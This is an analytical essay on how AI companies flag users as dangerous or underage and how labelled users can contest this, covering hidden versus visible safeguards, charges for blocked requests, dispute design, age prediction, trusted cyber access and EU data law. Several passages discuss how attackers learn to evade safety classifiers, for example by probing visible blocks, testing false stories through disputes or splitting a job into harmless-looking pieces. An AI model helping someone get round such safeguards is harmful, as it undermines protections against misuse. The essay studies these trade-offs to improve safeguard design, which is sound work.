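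The policy drew criticism within hours from both open-source researchers and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it lent weight to the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the limits could hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

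Anthropic backed down the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. It kept the restriction but said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for hacking and biology, and developers would receive a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company cited both its terms of service and national security; for example, it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

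Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so a hidden one can be narrower. Making the safeguard visible meant flagging more harmless requests, and Anthropic warned users that they might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

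This is a serious argument, because an attacker who sees a block knows the attempt failed, but may not notice a slightly worse answer. Two readers of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about how long attackers would take to notice, though neither had tested it. One thought Chinese developers would recognise the weakened answers within a few hours. The other doubted this, because people who had never seen Fable at full strength on such tasks would have nothing to compare the answers with.

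Anthropic's choices suggest that visible safeguards can be good enough. It used them from the start for hacking and biology, where a missed attacker could do the most immediate damage. The same essay raises the question of why the company didn't use hidden safeguards there too if they are more robust.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the low false positive rate. One reader of the essay reported seeing a notice of a fallback to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would have missed the switch without the notice. The day after Fable's launch, Understanding AI's writer asked it "What is protein?" and also triggered a fallback. A day later, the same question got a normal answer. It's unclear whether a complaint prompted that fix, but nobody would have known to complain if the safeguard had been hidden.

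A hidden safeguard might do more harm than a visible one even if it makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens the answers to 30 requests in every million, while a visible one wrongly reroutes 300 (both figures are invented). The hidden safeguard is better only if each of its mistakes does less than ten times as much harm as a mistake by the visible one. A visible fallback may delay a user by a few minutes, but a researcher who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened might spend days looking for the fault in their own work.

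The hidden limits also affected people whom the classifier never flagged. The essay describes friends in AI safety research, almost none of whom could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and who became very reluctant to use Fable at all. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he could not trust the model for his own field. When a fallback is visible, users who don't see one can be confident that they aren't being limited.

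Telling users the category can also reveal something about the company's motives. Anthropic now describes this category to developers as requests that could help build "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. A user who sees that description can argue that the restriction protects the company's business, while an attacker learns nothing useful from it.

### Charging for blocked requests

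Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests as a deterrent. In strategic classification terms, the charge raises the cost of trying again.

Blocked requests are charged at the normal price, so the charge depends on a request's length rather than on how suspicious it is. Fable 5's launch price was $10 per million input tokens, which are words or parts of words. A blocked request of 400 tokens therefore costs less than half a cent, and 10,000 of them cost about $40. A biologist who attaches 100,000 tokens of research papers pays $1 each time a request is blocked. The charge might discourage an amateur or an attack that needs millions of attempts, but it would hardly deter a state-backed group sending short prompts.

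Users who have turned on automatic switching also pay for the answer from Opus, but Anthropic credits them for part of the cost of processing the conversation twice.

Anthropic doesn't charge for blocks in the cyber category when they come before any output, even though hacking is one of its main concerns about Fable. Limiting the charge to the categories with the fewest false positives is a sensible way to avoid charging innocent users, but it also removes the deterrent where harmless users and attackers are hardest to tell apart.

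Anthropic could make the charge fairer by refunding it if a reviewer later decided that the request was harmless, or if an improved classifier let it through. Refunds would also give the company a small financial reason to reduce false positives, since it currently earns money from some of them.

### Making false disputes risky

A dispute procedure, unlike a fallback, lets attackers tell a reviewer a false story and find out whether it works. The company can respond by checking some of the stories. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how such checks change the incentives. The total deterrent to faking a claim is the effort it takes plus the expected loss from getting caught, which is the chance of detection multiplied by what the person would lose.

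In one example, a loan applicant can invent assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a genuine qualification at a cost of 0.6. Getting caught leaves the applicant worse off by 2 than getting the loan would. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of inventing assets is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the qualification instead. Lying stops being worthwhile when the lender detects 20% of fakes.

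Checks can make a claim useful even when it is easy to fake. The network administrator's statement about who runs the server is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger if the company often checks such statements and attackers have something to lose by lying.

In the model, people are best off when the company checks just enough to deter faking, because checks sometimes lead to false accusations. Someone who counts the harm to innocent people will prefer more frequent checks and milder penalties, but a firm that doesn't bear that harm will prefer rare checks and severe penalties. An AI company may face the same temptation, since closing the account of anyone whose appeal looks dishonest is much cheaper than checking documents.

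The model assumes that people know the risk of detection and respond rationally to it. A criminal group that can replace a closed account in five minutes has little to lose, however often the company checks.

### Limiting what attackers can learn

The penalty is more effective if users must verify their identity. An operator with fifty anonymous accounts could file fifty disputes, but verification would require fifty real or stolen identities. Anthropic already runs a portal where security professionals apply for its Cyber Verification Program. A company could require a similar check before showing the detailed evidence behind a danger label, while still telling all labeled users that they have a label and what category it is in. Some people, such as journalists investigating a hostile government, have good reasons to stay anonymous. They should still be able to file a dispute and get a less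 detailed reply.

A cap on disputes would limit how many stories each person could try. If a company allowed three disputes every three months, an attacker would usually learn little from three decisions by a human reviewer, because they can already send thousands of ordinary requests in that time and see which ones fall back. Anthropic limits ordinary attempts in a similar way by counting blocked requests towards a developer's rate limit, the maximum use allowed in a given period.

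But a low cap on disputes could stop a harmless security team from contesting twenty false positives on the same project. The company could avoid this by treating all twenty as one dispute. It could also give extra attempts to users who have won before, although an attacker who had won once with a false story would get them too.

Delaying feedback makes each attempt less useful to an attacker. If an attacker needs 20 rounds of feedback to perfect a story, instant decisions might let them finish in an afternoon, but seven-day reviews would make it take 20 weeks. The company might retrain the classifier in the meantime, as Anthropic did for biology about two months after Fable's launch. Delay works much better for evidence and dispute outcomes than for the first notice. A programmer who learns a week later that a weaker model wrote some code may already have built on it, and delaying the notice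 often wouldn't slow an attacker who can see at once that an answer is useless.

Giving only a general reason for a label can help harmless users without telling attackers enough to evade it. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, studied institutions that release true but incomplete information about their rules, such as an employer that tells job candidates which topics it will ask about but not the questions. They found that partial disclosure can produce more accurate decisions than full disclosure, because it can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same.

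In a numerical example from their paper, an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a cost of 0.75, and acceptance is worth 1. An applicant who knows the imitation will succeed gains 0.25. Suppose the institution instead gives a hint that leaves two rules equally likely, and the imitation would work under only one of them. The expected benefit falls to 0.5, which is less than the cost, so the applicant doesn't imitate. The qualified applicant passes without changing anything.

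A notice such as "cyber: this request appears to involve building an exploit" could work in a similar way. The administrator would know to explain who runs the server and why the test is necessary. An attacker would still not know which details had raised the score, or whether a particular change would lower it enough. But the reason must be specific enough for harmless users to answer it. Attackers probably learn very little from OpenAI's phrase "account activity", but so do wrongly restricted subscribers.

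Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the ideal amount to disclose is NP-hard when users may start with any beliefs about the rule. Attackers can also combine what they learn from many accounts, which could turn several vague reasons into a precise one. In Cohen and colleagues' model, the institution avoids this by releasing the same information to everyone. An AI company could do much the same by using a fixed explanation for each category, so an operator with fifty accounts would receive the same sentence fifty times. Evidence about a particular account can't be uniform, so verification, caps and delay would be most useful when disclosing it.

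## Whether proving age or identity can replace a dispute

Some services avoid disputes by letting users prove their age or identity. An adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager can show a passport, and a security tester whose work Claude keeps blocking can apply for trusted access. If the proof is good enough, the company lifts the restriction without deciding whether the label was wrong. This can be quicker than an appeal, and it reveals nothing about the classifier to attackers. But it works only if the proof addresses the concern behind the label.

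### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Suppose a 34-year-old nurse works nights, opened her ChatGPT account last month and uses it to help her son with algebra. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which accounts on its consumer plans belong to people under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the signals its model uses, including how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has given. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The nurse's new account, late hours and algebra questions could all make the model more likely to classify her as under 18, although OpenAI doesn't publish how much each signal matters.

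OpenAI's age prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. The prediction can also change later, so OpenAI may start treating an account as a teenager's after months of treating it as an adult's. OpenAI told Axios that a prediction can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). In the meantime, users get some added protections, but weaker ones than teenagers.

If the system decides that the nurse is probably under 18, it moves her to ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot there must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reduces graphic violence and avoids sexual or violent role play. The nurse might barely notice, but a novelist who writes violent scenes could lose a tool she uses for work.

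OpenAI emails the nurse and shows her a prompt in ChatGPT. Her account settings also display her age category, which she can't edit. She therefore learns how she has been labeled, but not which signals produced the label. OpenAI tells most users even less about danger labels on their accounts.

To change the category, she selects "Verify age" and goes to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on her country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If she uploads a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with her selfie. She can cover the document's number. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age. This goes further than correcting a credit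 file, because it also prevents the mistake from happening again.

In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly labelled users would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age", but its current help page says that availability varies by account. If a new prediction has moved users out of the adult version, they can verify at any time. Others have to check whether their settings offer the option. A fault in the mobile apps may show the verification button even to ineligible users. Users can confirm whether they are eligible by opening the verification page in a web browser and seeing whether Persona's process starts.

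OpenAI doesn't explain why some accounts are ineligible. It gives an email address for questions and objections about age prediction, but doesn't promise that anyone will review the label. The settings also hide the option to verify from users already classified as adults, so the nurse may have been unable to protect herself by verifying in advance.

### Missed teenagers and mislabelled adults

The best-documented mistakes are false negatives. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times classified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so a 12% error rate would mean missing about 12 million of them. The figure was reported in early 2026, and the system may have improved since. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly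 won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

ChatGPT also missed apparent teenagers in a later test. Over a week, testers from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent roughly 1,000 prompts from adult accounts. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written for the group, reported that ChatGPT never moved the testers to the teen version. In one reply, the chatbot discussed how people develop "at 13".

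OpenAI disputes that the group's testing reflects how its safeguards work in practice. It told Axios that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age. The test was also shorter than the two weeks a prediction can take, so it doesn't show that the system would have missed these users permanently. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full protections, especially after telling the chatbot their age.

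There is less evidence about adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in teen mode. It gave no count, and OpenAI hasn't published one on its age-prediction pages.

Even so, age labels are probably right much more often than danger labels, because teenagers are much more common than attackers. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million adult users and wrongly labels 2% of them (both figures are invented), but correctly labels 88 million of its 100 million minors. It would put 16 million adults in teen mode, about 15% of everyone with the label. In the earlier example of a service with 100 abusive accounts per million, 92% of the flags were wrong. A company can therefore reasonably apply an age label first and ask for proof afterwards, but it still needs a remedy that works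 for millions of people.

Verification can correct the label of an adult mistaken for a teenager, such as the nurse, but it won't fix the label of a 15-year-old who has the adult version and a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI also can't tell how many adults it has mislabelled from the number who verify, since some will put up with teen mode or leave.

### What trusted access gives security professionals

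Under trusted access schemes, users must provide proof before a company relaxes its restrictions on hacking requests. OpenAI announced its scheme as a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers in October 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
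|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Malware analysis, code review, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
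| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

An individual who wants OpenAI's Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, stricter login settings and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risk and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Once an approved user turns Daybreak on, some models refuse fewer requests. But the newest and strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, including independent researchers who have passed every check.

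Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID, a description of their security work and sometimes a live selfie. It aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. However, proving identity may not be enough for the network administrator who wanted a working exploit, because Anthropic puts exploit development in Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. The programme's list of models includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but not Fable. If the administrator's employer won approval, the administrator could use another model for the job, but the block on Fable might remain.

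Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. In the meantime, applicants keep any lower tier they qualified for. OpenAI's August guidance ruled out retries and appeals. By November, OpenAI allowed another attempt if the verification process offered one, but its support team still couldn't overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

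Applicants can also fail for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. In October, Anthropic's guidance listed several grounds for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The current version no longer contains the list. An honest tester in a country that Anthropic considers risky may therefore find it harder to learn why the application failed.

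Approval can also give users a right to dispute individual labels. In a letter to a participant in the programme, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and said its team would "review the specific block". Anthropic sent the letter in September, before it introduced the three tiers. Ordinary users can only send feedback about a fallback and aren't promised a review. Verification here determines who may dispute a label rather than replacing the dispute.

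### When verification goes wrong

A company that relies on verification to fix mistaken labels also needs a way to fix mistaken verifications. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its process and removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue. It accepted that the error was its own and apologised, but told those users to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

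One affected user posted about this on OpenAI's community forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. The user had had access for more than a month, lost it because of a technical fault and reapplied as instructed. The new check found them ineligible. Support said it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. The fault may also have caused the earlier approval, so the refusal could be correct, but the user had no way to find out.

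In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user suspected that OpenAI's stored result didn't match Persona's and asked whether anyone had compared the two records. Support didn't answer the question, but replied that it couldn't override results, disclose reasons or offer an appeal. A credit-reporting dispute can fix this kind of mistake, because an investigator can compare two records without judging anyone's intentions.

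OpenAI warns that its separate identity check for organisations that use its API can fail if a document is expired, blurry or damaged. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a user reported that the check had locked them out over a mismatch in the document's language. A reply in the thread confirmed that the user couldn't try again, even with the right documents.

These are individual accounts, and most people may verify without trouble. Still, they show that a failed check can become a new label. A user whom a classifier had wrongly flagged ended up with a record of failing an identity check, which is harder to explain and might look worse.

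### What a passport can settle

A document can disprove an age label. If the nurse's passport is genuine and belongs to her, she is 34, not 15, whatever her conversations suggest. OpenAI can correct the label without knowing why she asks about algebra or uses ChatGPT at night. A selfie is weaker evidence because it gives only another estimate of her age, but a document can settle the question if that estimate is wrong.

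A danger label is a prediction about what someone will do, and a passport can't disprove that prediction. Criminals can have valid passports, and someone with excellent credentials may decide to attack a former employer. Verification can at most make an attack less likely, because people who have given their real names are easier to prosecute and can't return as easily after a ban.

Verification can greatly reduce the risk of an attack and still leave it too high to justify answering. In the earlier example, a weaker answer cost a harmless user $5 and a successful attack cost $5 million, so blocking was worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack was above about one in a million. Suppose one exploit request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, but only one in 100,000 does among verified users (both figures are invented). The risk is a hundred times lower for verified users, but still ten times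 too high. The company should relax its safeguards for them only on work where a successful attack would cost less than about $500,000.

This is a good reason for schemes like Daybreak to have tiers and to keep some safeguards after approval. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, likens Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers. A bank verifies a new customer's identity, then watches for activity that looks unusual for that customer. Anthropic likewise requires participants to let it retain data so it can monitor them for misuse.

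Some facts about hacking requests can be proved, though. The administrator could show that they control the server, for example by placing a file on it that Anthropic specifies. Anthropic already has applicants who link a cloud account run a command to show that they administer it. But an exploit that works on the administrator's server will also work on other people's servers with the same flaw. Proving control of the server shows that the administrator has a legitimate use for the exploit, but not that they will use it only for that purpose.

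Proving identity also doesn't correct many other mistakes. If the novelist sent OpenAI her passport, her safety summary would still attribute her narrator's suicidal thoughts to her. The recruiter who pasted résumés into ChatGPT needed someone to read the conversation. Neither company mentions clearing earlier flags in its guidance on trusted access, so even an approved user may keep a mistaken record that affects later decisions.

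### Who bears the cost of proof

Verification puts the burden of correcting the company's mistake on users. The nurse has to give a company she didn't choose an image of her face, and perhaps her passport, to get back a service she already had. One user quoted by TechRadar called age prediction a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

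The risk is smaller if Persona deletes the images quickly. If eight million mislabelled adults verified at an even rate over a year, and Persona kept each person's images for seven days, it would hold images of about 150,000 people at any time. A thief who broke in once would get only those. But a face or passport is much harder to replace than a password, and the nurse would be taking the risk only to correct an error.

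Some people can't provide the proof. An adult without a valid identity document can use a selfie where Persona accepts one, but an adult who looks 16 may need the document. Where Persona requires both, as it may in Italy, nobody can verify their age without a document. OpenAI could offer these users a human review. They might point to a long work history in their conversations or ask an employer to vouch for them. The review would be slower and easier to fool, but wrongly giving one teenager the adult version is a much smaller risk than giving an attacker a working exploit.

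Professionals outside institutions face a different problem, because both companies reserve their least restricted tiers mainly for organisations. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks a small testing firm without industry credentials for a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certifications and evidence of recent client work. A self-taught tester who works alone can't meet these conditions, however good or honest they are. The conditions make impersonation harder, since stealing a passport is easier than building a plausible company. But they measure how established someone is, and that is only loosely related to whether they will misuse a model.

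Companies could spare many of these people the need for verification by moving to request-level checks, as OpenAI planned in February. If a classifier flagged a researcher's odd request, the researcher would lose one answer instead of having to prove their identity to regain access to the model. The change seems incomplete, because in November 2026 OpenAI could still suspend whole organisations from its specialised cyber models. Request-level checks also make it harder to spot an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. Some account-level labels will therefore probably remain, and people will need a way to contest them.

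### Age-check rules that require a way to object

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, services that children are likely to use must accept complaints from people who can't reach content because the service misjudged their age. They must take appropriate action and have a complaints procedure that is transparent and easy to use, including for children. Parliament wrote these duties for search engines and for services where users share content with one another, so it is less clear how far they cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

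Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A platform that asks for government ID must also offer a reasonable alternative way to prove age. In its guidance, the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also expects platforms to let people seek a review if they think a decision about their age was wrong. The rules don't target general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

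Even a small error rate in judging users' ages can affect many people. Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts in Australia that it believed belonged to under-16s, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. If only 1% of those decisions were wrong, 7,500 people would need a way to recover their accounts.

Most of them could prove their age with a document or a selfie, and a platform that offered both would easily resolve their complaints. The British duty and the Australian guidance matter most to the others, such as a 17-year-old who has no passport and looks younger than 17. That person has already tried to verify their age and failed, and the platform still has to answer the complaint.

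## What European and American law already gives a labelled user

British and Australian rules on age checks expect platforms to deal with complaints about age labels. Someone labelled a possible hacker or a suicide risk has to rely on broader laws about personal data, online platforms and automated decisions. For each law, the user needs to know whether it covers the label, what they can demand, and how the company could refuse.

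The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives labelled users the most protection. Unlike the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it applies to records a company keeps only for its own use.

### Seeing a label under the GDPR

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments. A note that an account's owner may be building malware is also an assessment of a person, so the GDPR almost certainly covers it.

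Under Article 15 of the GDPR, users can ask a company whether it holds data about them and get a copy. They can also learn why the company uses the data, where it came from, who has received it and how long the company will keep it. The company has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex.

The novelist could therefore ask OpenAI for the safety summary that confuses her with her narrator. A Claude user could ask whether Anthropic has turned on enhanced filters and which violations it has recorded. If Anthropic stored a score for the account, the score would be personal data too, but the threshold probably wouldn't be, because it applies to everyone.

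A company can withhold data if disclosure would harm the rights of others, which include its own trade secrets, but it can't use this to refuse everything. EU countries can also make exceptions by law. Ireland, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have the subsidiaries that serve EU users, restricts access when necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect crime. Either company could plausibly use that exception to withhold the evidence behind a hacking label. It would be much harder to use it against the novelist, since nobody suspects her of a crime.

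People who use OpenAI's models through another developer's app may find it harder to learn why OpenAI blocked them. OpenAI may know them only by a safety identifier that the developer supplies. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data isn't always personal data for a recipient that can't work out whom it describes. OpenAI could rely on that ruling and argue that it can't tell who the user is. The developer knows who the user is, but may not know the reason for the block.

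### Whether a prediction can be inaccurate

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. In *Nowak*, the Court said a candidate can't use this right to improve his exam answers afterwards, because wrong answers accurately show what he knew at the time. But he could use it if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

The network administrator who asked for an exploit is like the exam candidate who gave wrong answers, while the novelist is more like a candidate whose script was mixed up with someone else's.

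Predictions are harder to correct. In guidelines completed in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities describe a medical computer system that places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never develops it, the profile was not necessarily inaccurate, because it stated only a probability. The patient can still add a statement, for example that a more advanced system using more information reached a different result.

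A company could therefore make a label harder to correct by wording it cautiously. If a user is harmless, "this user is an attacker" is false, but "this user has a 5% chance of being an attacker" may still be a fair estimate. As with a credit score, the user would do better to dispute the facts behind the estimate, such as who sent the flagged messages.

Article 18 lets the user demand that a company stop using a disputed record for most purposes while the company checks it. One exception allows continued use to protect another person's rights. A company would surely invoke this exception for a hacking label, so the user would probably stay restricted during the dispute. The exception fits the novelist's safety summary badly, because OpenAI wants to protect the novelist herself.

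### When a machine makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to a right to contest the label's effects. It restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

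Even when a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person can give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. OpenAI could argue that it can't offer ChatGPT safely without automated labels. If a court agreed, OpenAI could keep labelling users automatically, but it would have to give a human review to anyone the labels significantly affected.

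Most labels probably don't affect people enough to qualify. The authorities' guidelines count the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect, so automatically closing a paid account probably qualifies. Giving a user a single answer from Opus instead of Fable almost certainly doesn't. A restriction that lasts several weeks might, especially if the user needs the model for work.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied negative information about them. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. Had the Court agreed, the applicant might have been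 unable to get an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

That reasoning could apply when a developer closes someone's account because OpenAI flagged them. It could also apply when the same company runs the classifier and employs the reviewer. If the reviewer almost always follows the score, the company can't easily claim that a human made the decision.

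In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but Dun & Bradstreet might satisfy the duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result.

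Such an explanation is harmless for a phone contract but could help an attacker evade a hacking label. The Court left a way to handle this conflict through a form of closed review. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see, so the company can't settle the matter just by calling its classifier secret.

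The novelist could also invoke Article 22's rule on health data, which covers a note about suicidal thoughts even if the note is wrong. The rule generally bars significant automated decisions based on such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. But she would still have to show that the note affected her significantly, and a withheld answer about a sedative may not be enough.

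### Ola's fraud scores and Uber's closed accounts

The closest decided cases concern drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers, mostly from Britain, who wanted to know how the companies' software assessed them.

Ola assigned drivers a fraud probability score and used it as one factor in allocating rides. Like a danger label, the score was a prediction that someone might misuse the service, and Ola had produced it for its own use. The court ordered Ola to give the drivers meaningful information about how it used the score in automated decisions. It also ruled that the drivers should see internal profiles and performance tags that the companies kept about them.

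Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud. It said employees had reviewed the cases, but an Amsterdam court found their involvement was not much more than symbolic. The court therefore applied the rules on automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain the closures. It rejected the argument that explanations would expose trade secrets, because it considered the harm to drivers of losing work without being told why much greater. Another Amsterdam court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

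These rulings would help someone whose account an AI company has closed. If the company rejected an appeal within minutes, as OpenAI reportedly did in one case, a court could ask what the reviewer had read in that time and whether they had the authority to override the classifier.

AI users have a weaker case than the drivers in two respects. The drivers earned their living through the apps, while most people use Claude or ChatGPT as customers. Ola was mainly concerned about fraud, whereas an AI company could argue that an explanation might help someone build a weapon. The Dutch appeal court's decision also doesn't bind courts in other countries, and it gave the drivers information about the score but no ruling that the score was wrong.

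### The EU's proposed changes

The drivers' claims relied on access requests, which the EU is now considering restricting. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

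EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that companies could refuse a request, delay it or charge for it on the ground that it wasn't exclusively about data protection. This could hurt labelled users, who usually want their access back more than they want to inspect their data. At present, the reason for a request doesn't matter. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice allowed a patient to demand his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist.

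EU governments have since moved away from parts of the proposal. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), concentrated on requests made with abusive intent, such as demanding one's data and then offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. That rule should pose little risk to a user who only wants to dispute a label.

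The Commission also wanted to make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. However, the June draft still stated that a company could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. This would help AI companies defend automated labelling, but it wouldn't by itself remove the right to human review.

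EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. It keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The privacy group noyb objects to another part of the text, arguing in *AI* (2026) that it would let companies use personal data "in the context of AI" almost without limit. If noyb is right, it would be harder to argue that a company shouldn't have created a label at all, but noyb acknowledges that the text refers to people's existing right to object.

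None of these changes is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament was due to settle its position in February and that the two institutions would then have to negotiate. Until they agree, the existing GDPR applies.

### Which services owe users an appeal

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a more complete appeal procedure than the GDPR, but only on some services. A host, which stores information users provide, must give reasons when it restricts users for illegal content or breaking its terms. An online platform, which is a host that also spreads users' information to the public, must offer appeals as well.

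| Service | Statement of reasons | Internal complaint | Outside settlement | Risk assessment and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Yes | No | No | No |
| Online platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if very large |
| Search engine | No | No | No | Only if very large |

The statement of reasons has to describe the facts behind the restriction, the rule the user broke and any use of automation. On a platform, the user then has at least six months to complain, and the company can't decide the complaint by software alone. A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent settlement body. The platform has to take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

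These rules would suit account-level labels well, because they cover partial suspensions of a service as well as closed accounts. But an AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into the table. ChatGPT stores users' conversations, which is a reason to call it a host, but it also writes the replies. Private chats don't look like a platform because they don't reach the public, but features that let users publish to strangers, such as a public store of custom chatbots, fit that description better.

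Even if ChatGPT is a host, OpenAI could argue that a precautionary label, such as its extra cyber and biology checks, doesn't require a statement of reasons because it doesn't accuse the user of breaking a rule. Such a label could therefore leave an innocent user with fewer rights than an accusation would.

In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic says that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA, and it doesn't list them all. The report describes blocking web addresses in search results, which Anthropic does with an outside search provider, and acting against accounts that break its rules. It treats some of Claude's built-in safety protections as partly outside the DSA. A user with enhanced filters can't tell from the report whether Anthropic would owe them a statement of reasons.

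### What ChatGPT's designation adds

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer questions with or without searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

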